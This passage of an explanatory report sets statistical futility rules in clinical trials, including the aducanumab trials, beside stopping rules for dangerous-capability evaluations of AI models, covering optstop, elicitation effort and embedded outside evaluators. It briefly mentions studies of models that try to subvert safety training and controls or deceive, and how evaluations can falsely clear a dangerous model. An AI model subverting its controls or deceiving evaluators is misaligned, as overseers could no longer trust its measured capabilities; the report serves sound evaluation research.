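A binding boundary has a small statistical advantage. Some useless treatments start badly but would still reach significance by luck at the end. If the trial must stop when early results are bad, those false positives can't happen, so the investigators can lower the final critical value and keep the same alpha. Suppose the trial with 90% power has a binding boundary at a z of 1.0 halfway through. The final critical value can then drop from 1.96 to about 1.85 with alpha still at 2.5%. But if the investigators would always have continued regardless of the boundary, the true alpha with a critical value of 1.85 is about 3.2%.

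With a non-binding boundary, the investigators keep the critical value at 1.96, as though the futility rule didn't exist. Alpha is then at most 2.5% whether or not they follow the rule, and about 2.0% if they always do.

Nobody can calculate the trial's exact power in advance, because nobody knows when the investigators will override the rule. Schüler and colleagues use binding boundaries in their calculations for this reason, though they say that real trials usually have non-binding ones. Continuing past the boundary can only restore power, so if the investigators stop only when the rule requires it, the trial loses no more power than it would if they always followed the rule.

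If investigators stop a trial for futility before it crosses the boundary, beta rises, but alpha is still controlled because a trial stopped for futility never declares that the treatment works. For an AI evaluator whose null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, a non-binding rule therefore guards against false alarms but not against giving up too soon and clearing a dangerous model.

### What regulators recommend

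Drug regulators focus on alpha because it limits how often useless drugs reach patients, which largely explains why they favour non-binding rules. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, recommends them in its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft says that investigators should set out and justify their futility rule in advance, but that the decision to stop usually can't follow an algorithm and may have to take account of safety and other measures of whether the treatment works. A sponsor with a binding rule would have to stop even if this other information favoured continuing, or else compromise the trial's result.

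ICH members endorsed the draft E20 guideline on 25 June 2025, and regulators then invited comments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released it that September, labeled "Not for implementation". Eglovitch reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026) that companies in Europe broadly praised the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one. ICH's assembly met again in June and November 2026. Eglovitch's account of the June meeting, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026), doesn't mention E20. GMP Publishing's trade news page *ICH* names only one of the guidelines adopted in November, on the stability of medicines, so the status of E20 is unclear.

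The draft doesn't replace existing national guidance until ICH agrees on a final version. In the United States, the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs still applies. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported that this guidance also lets a monitoring committee depart from the planned algorithm.

### The data monitoring committee

In a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee normally reviews the interim results to apply the futility rule. Its members have no conflicts of interest, no other role in the trial and no position with the sponsor (the company or institution that runs the trial). ICH recommends that at least one member be a statistician with experience of interim monitoring. Before the trial starts, the sponsor and the committee agree on the rules, and a charter sets out the meeting schedule, what the reports contain and how they are kept confidential.

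In most such trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the treatment. The committee sees unblinded data, which show the results for each treatment group. A separate group of statisticians, also independent of the sponsor, prepares the reports. ICH strongly recommends that nobody else see these results while the trial is running.

Pocock worried that early results would change how investigators behave, and patients can react to them too. If patients hear halfway through that the estimated benefit is small, fewer may enrol and more may skip doses or drop out, so the trial may fail even if the treatment works.

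Even a decision to continue can reveal information about the interim result. If a trial must stop when z is below 0.5 and it continues, anyone who knows the rule can infer that z was at least 0.5. ICH suggests putting the details of such rules in a confidential document that the people running the trial can't see. A non-binding rule also helps, since outsiders can't be sure that the committee followed it.

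The committee recommends whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor decides. If the committee recommends continuing, the sponsor should learn nothing more. If it recommends stopping, it may share key results on benefits and harms with a few designated people at the sponsor who don't work on the trial.

The committee may have good reasons to override a futility rule. Patients on the treatment may have fewer serious side effects even though the main outcome looks poor, or another trial may have just reported that a similar drug works. The low chance of success may also depend on what the calculation assumes about future patients. If the conditional power is 4% assuming the current trend continues but 51% assuming the planned effect, the committee may reasonably want more data before giving up on the treatment.

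## How often have futility rules stopped the wrong trials?

Nobody can directly count the trials that futility rules wrongly stopped, because the results those trials would have had are unknown. Researchers have looked for indirect evidence instead, some by checking whether the data from stopped trials justified stopping, and others by applying futility rules to trials that ran to the end.

### Fifty-two trials that stopped

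*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) covers 52 randomised trials, found in the medical literature from 2010 to 2017, whose investigators reported stopping for futility. Most tested drugs, and companies sponsored about 40% of them.

The investigators often reported little about how they decided to stop. In 30 of the trials (58%), they reported no stopping rule set in advance. In six, the interim analysis itself was unplanned, and in one of these the monitoring committee asked for the analysis because the trial was having trouble with funding. Investigators in two trials claimed futility but reported no interim analysis, and those in 35 trials gave no statistical details to support the claim.

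Walter and colleagues then calculated conditional power for the 25 trials that had published enough data to do so but had not reported it. If the current trend continued, 23 of the 25 had less than a 15% chance of success. If the planned effect was real, only 8 had less than a 15% chance, and 6 had more than a 50% chance. Another 11 trials reported conditional power, but only 2 of those stated which assumption they had used.

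Walter and colleagues concluded that most of the stops were probably reasonable, provided that later patients would have resembled the earlier ones. They cite a study of trials in which the observed effects were much smaller than planned, which is a good reason to distrust the planned effect. But the current trend comes from the same disappointing data that prompted the stop, so a low figure based on that trend gives little independent support for stopping.

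Stopping also saved less than it might have. Data collection continued after the last interim analysis in about half of the 44 trials for which Walter and colleagues could determine whether it had.

### Rules applied to trials that finished

Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014), in *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, examined 33 British trials that had recruited patients between 2002 and 2008, only 8 of which had found an effect as large as planned. They simulated each trial 50,000 times using its actual final result and calculated the average conditional power at several points. They assumed that the remaining data would show the planned effect, which is the assumption that makes stopping least likely.

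At the halfway point, no trial would have stopped, even with a limit of 40%. With a look at 75% of the planned patients, when 23 trials were still recruiting, the results were:

| Stop if conditional power is below | Unsuccessful trials stopped | Successful trials stopped | Patients saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 of 19 | 0 of 4 | 634 |
| 30% | 10 of 19 | 0 of 4 | 807 |
| 40% | 14 of 19 | 0 of 4 | 1,390 |

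The 33 trials recruited about 20,300 patients, and a 30% limit would have avoided recruiting roughly 4% of them. A successful trial would have been stopped only with a 40% limit and an interim look at 80% of the patients or later. When Sully and colleagues counted any statistically significant result as a success, the only wrong stop came with a 40% limit and a look at 60%.

The method misses much of the risk of wrongly stopping a trial, so this record is less reassuring than it seems. When a trial of a good treatment is stopped wrongly, it is usually because the early patients happened to do badly. Averaging over 50,000 runs removes that bad luck, so each simulated trial behaves as though its interim data were typical.

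*Stopping clinical trials early for futility* (Jitlal, Khan and colleagues, 2011) reports more worrying results from ten cancer trials that had all reached their target size. Five had found no benefit and four a moderate one. A futility rule based on the current trend at the halfway point could have stopped four of the five trials with no benefit. It would have shortened three of those by 4 to 40 months each and saved £44,000 to £385,000 per trial. The fourth had already finished recruiting.

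But all four trials with a moderate benefit could also have stopped early for futility. Their conditional power under the current trend was 9% or less after a quarter of the patients had enrolled. They continued, and their final results showed a benefit that Jitlal and colleagues considered worthwhile for patients.

Moderate benefits are the hard case for any futility rule. Suppose a trial with 90% power stops a quarter of the way through if its conditional power on the current trend is 9% or less. It would stop 11% of the time if the treatment had the full planned effect, and 25% of the time if it had two-thirds of that effect. Four out of four is worse than this calculation predicts, though ten trials are too few to establish a rate.

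The share of stops that are mistakes also depends on how many treatments work. Suppose a quarter have the planned effect, close to the success rate in the British trials, and the rest do nothing. With one halfway look and a 20% limit based on the current trend, about 1 stop in 28 would be a mistake. That would rise to about 1 in 10 if the good treatments had only two-thirds of the planned effect, or to 1 in 4 if three-quarters of all treatments worked as planned. Medicine's record is therefore good partly because most treatments fail. An AI evaluator who has good reason to expect a capability in a new model should expect a larger share of stops to be wrong.

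### The aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015, the drug company Biogen began two essentially identical trials of it, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients in 20 countries. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main outcome was their decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory, thinking and everyday function.

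*Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes the futility rule for the two aducanumab trials. When about half of the patients in each trial had reached week 78, statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power, assuming that the effect in the remaining data would equal the estimate from both trials combined. A trial could stop if its conditional power was below 20%.

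Biogen raised the target dose for some patients while the trials were running. About 70% of the patients carried APOE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling and small bleeds more likely on the drug. In the high-dose group, carriers had a target of 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, compared with 10 mg for everyone else. In March 2017, after another study suggested that carriers could tolerate more, Biogen raised their target to 10 mg. The change affected more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE.

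If the drug works, and works better at higher doses, patients treated after the change should do better than those treated before it, so early results would no longer be a fair guide to later ones. The statistician Scott Emerson, who had years earlier criticised rules based on conditional power, thought Biogen should have dropped the futility analysis at that point. He also noted in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022) that the company left the rule unchanged.

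The analysis used data up to December 2018. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than patients on placebo. In ENGAGE, they had declined 15% more. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so the calculation assumed the drug would have almost no effect from then on. Conditional power was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. The data monitoring committee recommended stopping both trials, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it would.

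Biogen then analysed the extra data that had come in before the announcement. In EMERGE, the high dose now slowed decline by 22%, with a p-value of 0.012. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA asked for conditional power to be recalculated using each trial's own effect estimate. It stayed at 0% for ENGAGE but rose from 12% to 59% for EMERGE.

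### Why combining the trials backfired

There was a sensible reason to combine the estimates. If two trials test the same drug in the same way, their joint estimate of its effect is more precise than either one alone. Gallo and Roychoudhury worked out how much this helps, and what happens if the trials differ after all. They considered trials with 90% power, a look at the halfway point and a 20% limit:

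| Situation | Assumption about the data to come | Chance that an effective drug's trial reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, drug works as planned | That trial's own estimate | 9.2% |
| Two trials, drug works as planned in both | Combined estimate | 4.6% |
| Two trials, drug works in one and does nothing in the other | Combined estimate | 17% |

Combining the trials halves the risk of a wrong stop if they have the same underlying effect, and nearly doubles it if the drug has no effect in one of them. In the second case, combining also makes the trial with no effect less likely to be stopped. By the same calculation, that trial reaches the futility boundary 69% of the time, compared with 83% if it were judged alone.

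Gallo and Roychoudhury point out that investigators usually stop for futility when results are very weak and there is no plausible reason to expect improvement. EMERGE was the opposite case. When a trial's conditional power on its own trend is above 50%, it will almost always succeed if that trend holds. The committee could also see the gap between the two trials, which was a warning that the assumption behind the rule might be false.

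The rule was non-binding, so the committee and Biogen could have overridden it. They could also have continued the trials to a later analysis, an option Gallo and Roychoudhury think trial plans should allow for. According to Emerson, by March 2019 the trials had 15–20% more information than the futility analysis had used. The design Emerson prefers would not have stopped the trials, because at the halfway point it allows stopping only if conditional power on the current trend is below 1.5% in both trials.

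With that stricter limit, Emerson's design, which has four looks and can also stop early for benefit, lowers the power to detect the planned effect only from 90% to about 88%. A trial of a useless treatment ends, on average, with 58% of the planned data. Emerson also warns against using the same limit at every look. In this design, the limit is 1.5% at the halfway point and about 14% at three-quarters.

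### Was stopping a mistake?

In May 2019, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office and Biogen's head of research discussed the results at a conference. That June, the FDA told the company that "it would have been more appropriate if futility had not been declared". The two sides then worked together on the data. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between them in the year from July 2019.

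In October 2019, Biogen announced that it would apply for approval. Its chief executive called the futility analysis flawed because it hadn't taken proper account of the changes in dose, according to Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers. In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers suspected that the good result in EMERGE wasn't real and recommended another trial, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. Ten voted against approval, none voted for it and one abstained.

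The FDA's statisticians also opposed approval. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, under the brand name Aduhelm, because the drug reduced plaques, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. European regulators recommended refusal that December, and by May 2022 Biogen had withdrawn its applications in the European Union, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Australia, according to the TGA's *Australian Public Assessment Report for Aduhelm* (2023).

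The Alzheimer's researcher Lon Schneider, one of the fiercest critics, argued in *Aducanumab Trials Emerge But Don't Engage* (2022) that a futility stop amounts to a final analysis, so everything Biogen did with the data afterwards was post hoc. He was not persuaded by the defence that the assumptions had failed, because every ordinary trial assumes that early and late patients respond alike, and if two identical trials truly have different effects, neither confirms the other.

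Schneider explained the good result more simply: the placebo group in EMERGE may have declined unusually far by chance. Patients on the placebo declined by 1.74 points in EMERGE and 1.56 points in ENGAGE, while the other groups did much the same in both trials. That difference of 0.18 is nearly half of the high dose's apparent 0.39-point advantage in EMERGE.

Emerson agreed that the evidence was too weak for approval but disagreed about how a futility stop affects it. In Emerson's view, stopping makes an estimate less precise but doesn't change how to interpret its p-value, as long as the investigators chose the method of analysis in advance. Picking the better of two trials is a more serious problem. If a drug does nothing and investigators can choose the better-looking of two independent tests, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. Emerson put the corrected error rate for the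 EMERGE result at 2% or more, after 26 earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed.

Emerson's argument about p-values seems stronger, because an interim check for futility gives the drug no extra chance to pass. But the usual assurance that stopping for futility can't add false positives doesn't hold if the company later claims the stopped trial succeeded, as Biogen did with one of a pair of trials.

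None of this shows that aducanumab works, so nobody can say whether the rule stopped an effective drug. The decision is easier to fault on the evidence available, because EMERGE was on course to succeed, the rule's main assumption looked doubtful and the dose had changed. Continuing would at least have given a clearer answer. Schneider thought Biogen should have started a third trial in the spring of 2019, and Emerson pointed out in 2022 that such a trial could already have been running for two years.

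The FDA had required a confirmatory trial as a condition of approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 without establishing whether it worked, citing a change in priorities and denying any concerns about safety or effectiveness, according to the review *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

Some researchers took the case as a reason to give up futility analyses in Alzheimer's trials. Gallo and Roychoudhury disagree. They argue that a ban would imply that no result, however poor, could justify stopping, and that patients would go on taking risks for a treatment that clearly doesn't work. They add that companies may be more willing to begin long, expensive trials if they can stop them early. They accept that some trials have little need for a futility rule, such as short ones, or vaccine trials in which people receive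 the treatment quickly and investigators then follow them for a long time.

### When the benefit comes late

Early data can mislead even without a change of dose, because some treatments take time to work. The usual example is cancer immunotherapy, which prompts the immune system to attack a tumour and may take months to affect survival. Emerson lists both delayed benefits and effects that wear off among the things anyone applying a futility rule must consider.

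Suppose a treatment has no effect in the first half of a trial's data and twice the planned effect in the second half. Its average effect over the whole trial equals the planned effect, so the trial has a 90% chance of success if it runs to the end. Halfway through, though, its data look like those of a useless treatment. A 20% rule based on the current trend would stop the trial 83% of the time. If the rule instead assumed the planned effect for the rest of the trial, it would stop the trial 36% of the time, which is still high.

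More patients at the halfway look wouldn't fix this, because they would only show more precisely that nothing had happened yet. The investigators need longer follow-up or a biological reason to expect a change. Gallo and Roychoudhury suggest that committees ask whether later improvement is plausible before they stop a trial that measures the time until an event, such as death. Jitlal and colleagues likewise want enough events to have occurred before anyone stops a cancer trial.

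The same thing can happen in elicitation. If a team takes weeks to learn how to work with a new model, its first 60 failures may mostly reflect the team's inexperience, and a rule that extrapolates from those failures would end the work just as the team was getting good at it.

### Why stopped trials underestimate effects

Even when a treatment works, a trial that stops for futility will tend to report too small an effect. The rule selects trials with poor early results, which are partly due to bad luck. Later patients would usually dilute that bad luck, but a stopped trial doesn't enroll them.

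The error can be large. If the planned effect is real, and the trial with 90% power stops halfway whenever its chance of success under the current trend is below 20%, it will stop 9% of the time. The average estimate in those stopped trials is only about 22% of the true effect. Trials that continue overestimate the effect by about 4%, because their early results were, by chance, slightly better than average.

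If a reviewer combines many such trials and weights each by its size, the two errors cancel out. A reviewer who leaves out the stopped trials because they seem unreliable will therefore get an estimate that is too high. Walter and colleagues cite similar work on trials that can stop early for benefit, where including the stopped trials gave an essentially unbiased result.

The same selection affects an evaluator who uses the SPRT chart from the running example. Any model that the chart clears has an observed success rate below 2.5%, even if its true rate is 5% and it passed by luck. The observed rate is a poor estimate of what such a model can do, so a report that includes this rate should also give the stopping rule.

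A misleading estimate does more damage if it discourages anyone from checking it. Walter and colleagues describe a "freezing" effect, in which researchers become less likely to run another trial on the same question when doctors take a stopped trial at face value. Journals can make this worse by publishing stopped trials quickly because the results seem definitive. The same team had earlier combined three trials of ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injuries. Two had stopped for futility, and the team could not reach a firm conclusion about which method was better.

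## What stopping rules do AI evaluators use now?

AI evaluators have started to use sequential methods, mainly to save computing power. In a typical automated evaluation, the evaluator runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and repeats each one a fixed number of times to average out luck. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and repeating a task whose result is already clear wastes some of them. In 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that ends such repeats early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* briefly introduces the tool, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the statistics and reports the tests.

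### How optstop decides

Optstop tracks results by item and by grouping. An item is one task, such as a single maths problem, that the model attempts several times. A grouping is a set of items, usually one model's results on one benchmark. Optstop can stop repeating one item while the others continue, or end a whole grouping.

Optstop's main rule is to stop testing once the credible interval for the success rate is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. This interval, which optstop updates as results arrive, is a range that should contain the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). With a width of 5 percentage points, the estimate is good to within about 2.5 points either way. Optstop also pulls the estimate for an item with few attempts towards the average of the others in its grouping, so one lucky item has less influence.

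If the items differ a lot, reaching the chosen width might take an impractical number of attempts, so Optstop also has a stabilisation rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is nearly flat, because further attempts would then barely narrow the interval. To avoid stopping on a brief plateau, it waits for at least four slope estimates and checks that the narrowing isn't speeding up again.

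Both rules can end testing too early when a model almost always fails. A run of failures soon produces a narrow interval, but the evaluator may be looking for a rare success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which in effect reduces a 5-point target to 1 point. It also requires the line to be five times flatter.

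In the running example, the evaluator keeps repeating one prompt, which optstop would treat as a single item. With a target of 5 points, the precision rule would stop testing after about 58 consecutive failures without the extra caution and about 295 with it. Using the SPRT chart, the evaluator clears the model after 72 failures.

An estimate can be precise enough to stop without showing whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the model succeeds twice in 135 attempts. The credible interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.1%, which is narrow enough to stop, and the observed rate of 1.5% is too high to trigger the extra caution. But the interval includes both the acceptable rate of 1% and the dangerous rate of 5%, so the evaluator would stop without knowing which is closer to the truth. The SPRT would continue to at least 152 attempts. An evaluator who uses optstop to check a threshold should choose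 a target width smaller than the gap between the two rates, which is 4 percentage points here.

### How well it worked

Pilditch tested optstop in shadow mode, in which the evaluation runs to the end while the tool records where it would have stopped. The nine settings covered three kinds of score (pass or fail, a 0–10 rubric, and a continuous scale) at low, middle and high performance. Nearly all had 2,000 planned attempts, ten on each of 200 items. The pass-or-fail settings ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo scoring about 5% on hard maths problems to GPT-4o scoring about 83% on general knowledge. In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks with a limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens, which varied the quality of its work.

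Optstop would have stopped early in all nine settings, saving 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pass-or-fail scoring saved the least on average, because each result carries little information.

Much of the saving came from planning more attempts than were needed. Pilditch also drew random samples of the same size as the shortened runs, and for pass-or-fail scores their averages were within 0.017 of the full result. Most of those 2,000 attempts were unnecessary, whichever ones the evaluator dropped, and an evaluation with fewer planned attempts would have less to cut. The advantage of optstop is that evaluators can find out during the run how many attempts are enough.

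The nine settings also did not test the rare-success safeguard, because the lowest score was near 5% and the safeguard is triggered at 1%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%, after raising the trigger to 10% so that it would operate. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. An even stricter safeguard used most of the 2,000 attempts and added little accuracy.

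That test supports the safeguard but not necessarily its default trigger. The estimate after 120 attempts was 2.7%, so if optstop uses that estimate to decide whether to be cautious, a 1% trigger would not have prevented the early stop. The estimate was too high, which is the safer error because it leads to a false alarm rather than a false clearance.

### Other sequential tools

A credible interval depends on a statistical model, and it can miss the true value more often than expected from its stated probability. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Evaluators who need a firm limit on false clearances may prefer intervals based on anytime-valid tests, which keep their error rate no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

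*CELEUS* (2026) offers intervals of this kind for a fixed pool of questions. It picks the most informative questions to grade and uses a smaller model's predictions to fill in scores for the rest. In experiments, it reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer graded questions than competing methods. But the model under test must first answer every question in the pool, so the method only reduces grading. That would help a team that pays biologists to mark answers, but not one whose main cost is running an agent for hours.

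Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use older models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then choose questions that should narrow the interval fastest. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules.

### Precise measurement and good elicitation

All these tools help evaluators decide whether they have measured the success rate under a given set-up precisely enough. For a null result, evaluators also need to know whether the set-up itself is good enough, and they can't learn that from more attempts with the same set-up.

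In the GPT-4 Turbo example, the first testers could have used optstop to tell when their low score on buffer overflows was precise, but not to learn that a better scaffold would raise it. A precise measurement of a poor set-up may even be harmful if readers take the narrow interval as a sign that the testers tried hard.

Optstop assumes that the order of attempts within a grouping doesn't matter, which stops being true if a tester improves the prompt halfway through. Pilditch recommends a separate grouping for each factor the evaluator varies that might affect performance. Each new set-up therefore starts its own count, and the tester has to decide without optstop whether to try another.

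A futility rule has the same gap. Conditional power assumes that the remaining attempts will use the same set-up as the earlier ones. That is reasonable in a drug trial, where the treatment is fixed. In elicitation, however, much of the work is finding a good set-up, so a futility rule can justify ending a batch of attempts with one scaffold, but not ending the search for a better one.

AISI presents optstop as a response to a related problem. It had found that evaluations with fixed budgets can underestimate what newer agents can do, while larger budgets make each wasted run more expensive. Skipping needless repeats saves money that evaluators could choose to spend on longer attempts or better scaffolds.

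### How much elicitation is enough?

Published protocols give more guidance on searching for a good set-up than on when to end the search. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is among the most detailed recent guidance. It recommends splitting tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring by hand, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It advises evaluators not to look at the final set while tuning, because they might end up with a set-up that suits only those tasks. It also recommends recording every setting tried, including those dropped.

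The network recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of tasks. It offers no similar calculation for elicitation effort, only general advice to balance thoroughness against cost. It leaves the testing of agents mostly to other documents, including an example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

AISI's elicitation checklist asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. Exhausting the known techniques is a demanding standard, but it can't cover techniques that nobody on the team has thought of.

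The Frontier Model Forum describes a quick comparison with an older model, which also depends on elicitation. The forum recommends consistent prompting across models, but the international network warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. If testers reuse prompts they developed for the older model, the new one may look weaker than it is.

Reading the transcripts of failed attempts gives testers some idea of whether more work would improve the results. The network suggests looking for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, which testers can often fix. If these problems cause many of the remaining failures, it is too early to stop. The case for stopping is stronger if the model reasons badly about the task itself and nobody can suggest a fix, although a different team might find one.

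### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Deciding whether a set-up is good enough takes judgement, and the developer has a stake in the answer. Clinical trials use a data monitoring committee to manage a similar conflict. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies, but in a different role from that of a monitoring committee.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

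In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six studies whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to keep them safe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Both projects mainly examine how models behave, rather than how hard testers tried to draw out a dangerous capability.

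OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

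| | What they see | What they can publish | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Interim results for each treatment group, which the sponsor doesn't see | Nothing while the trial runs | Recommends stopping or continuing; the sponsor decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Its own reports, with redactions in set categories | Reports on decisions that Anthropic makes |
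| Assessors at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential details and ask for delays | Give their findings to OpenAI and the public |

A monitoring committee keeps what it knows secret, whereas embedded evaluators start out knowing less than the developer, try to learn what it knows, and then publish their findings. Elicitation teams would struggle to copy the committee's secrecy because they have to study failures to improve the set-up. Holding back a final set of tasks gives some of the same protection, since nobody can tune a prompt to results they haven't seen.

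METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of what outsiders can publish in practice. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. A developer could object to publishing a full elicitation record for the same reason, since an account of which scaffolds work best would also help competitors.

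## Which mistake is worse when the effect being sought is a danger?

Testers may stop before finding a real effect or keep looking for one that doesn't exist. A drug trial and a test for a dangerous capability have the same four possible outcomes, but the consequences fall on different people.

| | Drug trial | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect is real, testers stop | Patients lose a useful drug and the sponsor loses a product | The public faces a dangerous model without extra safeguards |
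| Effect is real, testers continue | Patients on placebo wait while the trial gathers proof | The developer will probably have to pay for safeguards |
| No effect, testers stop | Patients avoid a useless treatment and the sponsor saves money | The developer saves time and computing power |
| No effect, testers continue | Patients bear side effects for nothing and the sponsor pays | The developer pays for more testing and may release the model late |

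A drug company that stops too soon loses a product it has spent years developing, so it has a strong reason to keep going. An AI developer that stops looking too soon releases its model earlier and saves the cost of safeguards, while other people bear most of any resulting harm.

Medicine has traditionally treated missing a useful drug as a lesser mistake than accepting a useless one. Trials usually allow a 5% chance of declaring a useless treatment effective and a 20% chance of missing a useful one, according to *The fossilization of randomized clinical trials*. The paper gives the example of anticoagulants after a heart attack. Most early trials found 25–30% fewer deaths, but the investigators declared the results null because they weren't statistically significant. Chalmers and colleagues later reanalysed the data, and larger trials showed that the drugs work. Researchers could correct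 that mistake by running more trials. Wrongly concluding that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability may be harder to correct, because someone may misuse or steal the model before anybody tests it again.

Trials also have an ethical reason to stop early, which is to protect patients. Ciolino and colleagues say a futility check may be essential in large trials or those with vulnerable patients. According to *Stakeholder perspectives on adaptive clinical trials*, the FDA lists ethics among the main advantages of stopping early. Running a model another hundred times puts no patients at risk. Some evaluations can harm outsiders, as AISI's cyber tests did, but better containment addresses that more directly than fewer attempts would.

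### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose the evaluator in the running example clears a model if its first 30 attempts all fail. A model with a 1% success rate fails 30 times in a row 74% of the time, so this rule would end most tests of acceptable models early. But a model with a 5% success rate also fails 30 times in a row 21% of the time. Many drug trials accept about that chance of missing a real effect, but here about one in five dangerous models like this would pass.

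Whether 30 failures are enough to clear the model depends on how much worse a false clearance is than needless safeguards. If the evaluator initially considered success rates of 5% and 1% equally likely, there is now about a 22% chance that the model is dangerous and a 78% chance that safeguards would be unnecessary. Clearing the model does less expected harm than adding safeguards only if a false clearance is less than about 3.4 times as bad as needless safeguards. If it is 10 times as bad, the evaluator should want 56 straight failures, and each further tenfold increase adds about 56 more.

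Nobody can estimate these costs reliably. A false clearance does no harm if nobody misuses the model. But thresholds like Anthropic's CB-2 concern weapons that could kill many people, so 3.4 seems much too low.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The running example has so far treated a model as acceptable until the data show otherwise, just as a drug trial assumes that a treatment has no effect. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that AI evaluators often make this assumption without stating it. If they can't get a model to do well on proxy tasks, they infer that it is safe.

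In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) recommended choosing the null hypothesis by first deciding which mistake is more important to avoid. That mistake becomes the type I error, and the null hypothesis is the claim the tester would wrongly reject by making it. The tester then keeps the chance of that mistake low and makes the other mistake as unlikely as possible.

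Neyman's example was a test in mice of whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer may care more about avoiding a false accusation and choose "the additive does not cause cancer" as the null hypothesis. A consumer would choose "the additive causes cancer" and want strong evidence before rejecting it.

An evaluator acting for the public is in the consumer's position, so the null hypothesis should be that the capability is at or above the threshold. In the running example, this means a success rate of 5% or more.

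| | Null hypothesis: the model is acceptable | Null hypothesis: the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error | Needless safeguards | False clearance |
| Type II error | False clearance | Needless safeguards |
| If the test ends without rejecting the null | The model passes | The developer adds safeguards |

If every attempt fails, the evaluator needs 59 attempts to reject the new null hypothesis at the 5% level and 90 at the 1% level. A test that allows for an occasional lucky success must be longer.

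The choice of null hypothesis matters most for an AI model that has only just crossed a danger threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) assumes that testers place danger on a single scale and report the highest level their tests reveal. It also assumes that tests can miss a danger but never exaggerate one, so the reported level is a lower bound. The chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold starts at zero and rises as the model moves further past it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, a model must be about 4.3 times as far past the threshold for a 95% chance of detection as for a 50% chance. An evaluator who treats every undetected danger as absent will therefore tend to recognize a crossing late.

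### What futility means after the reversal

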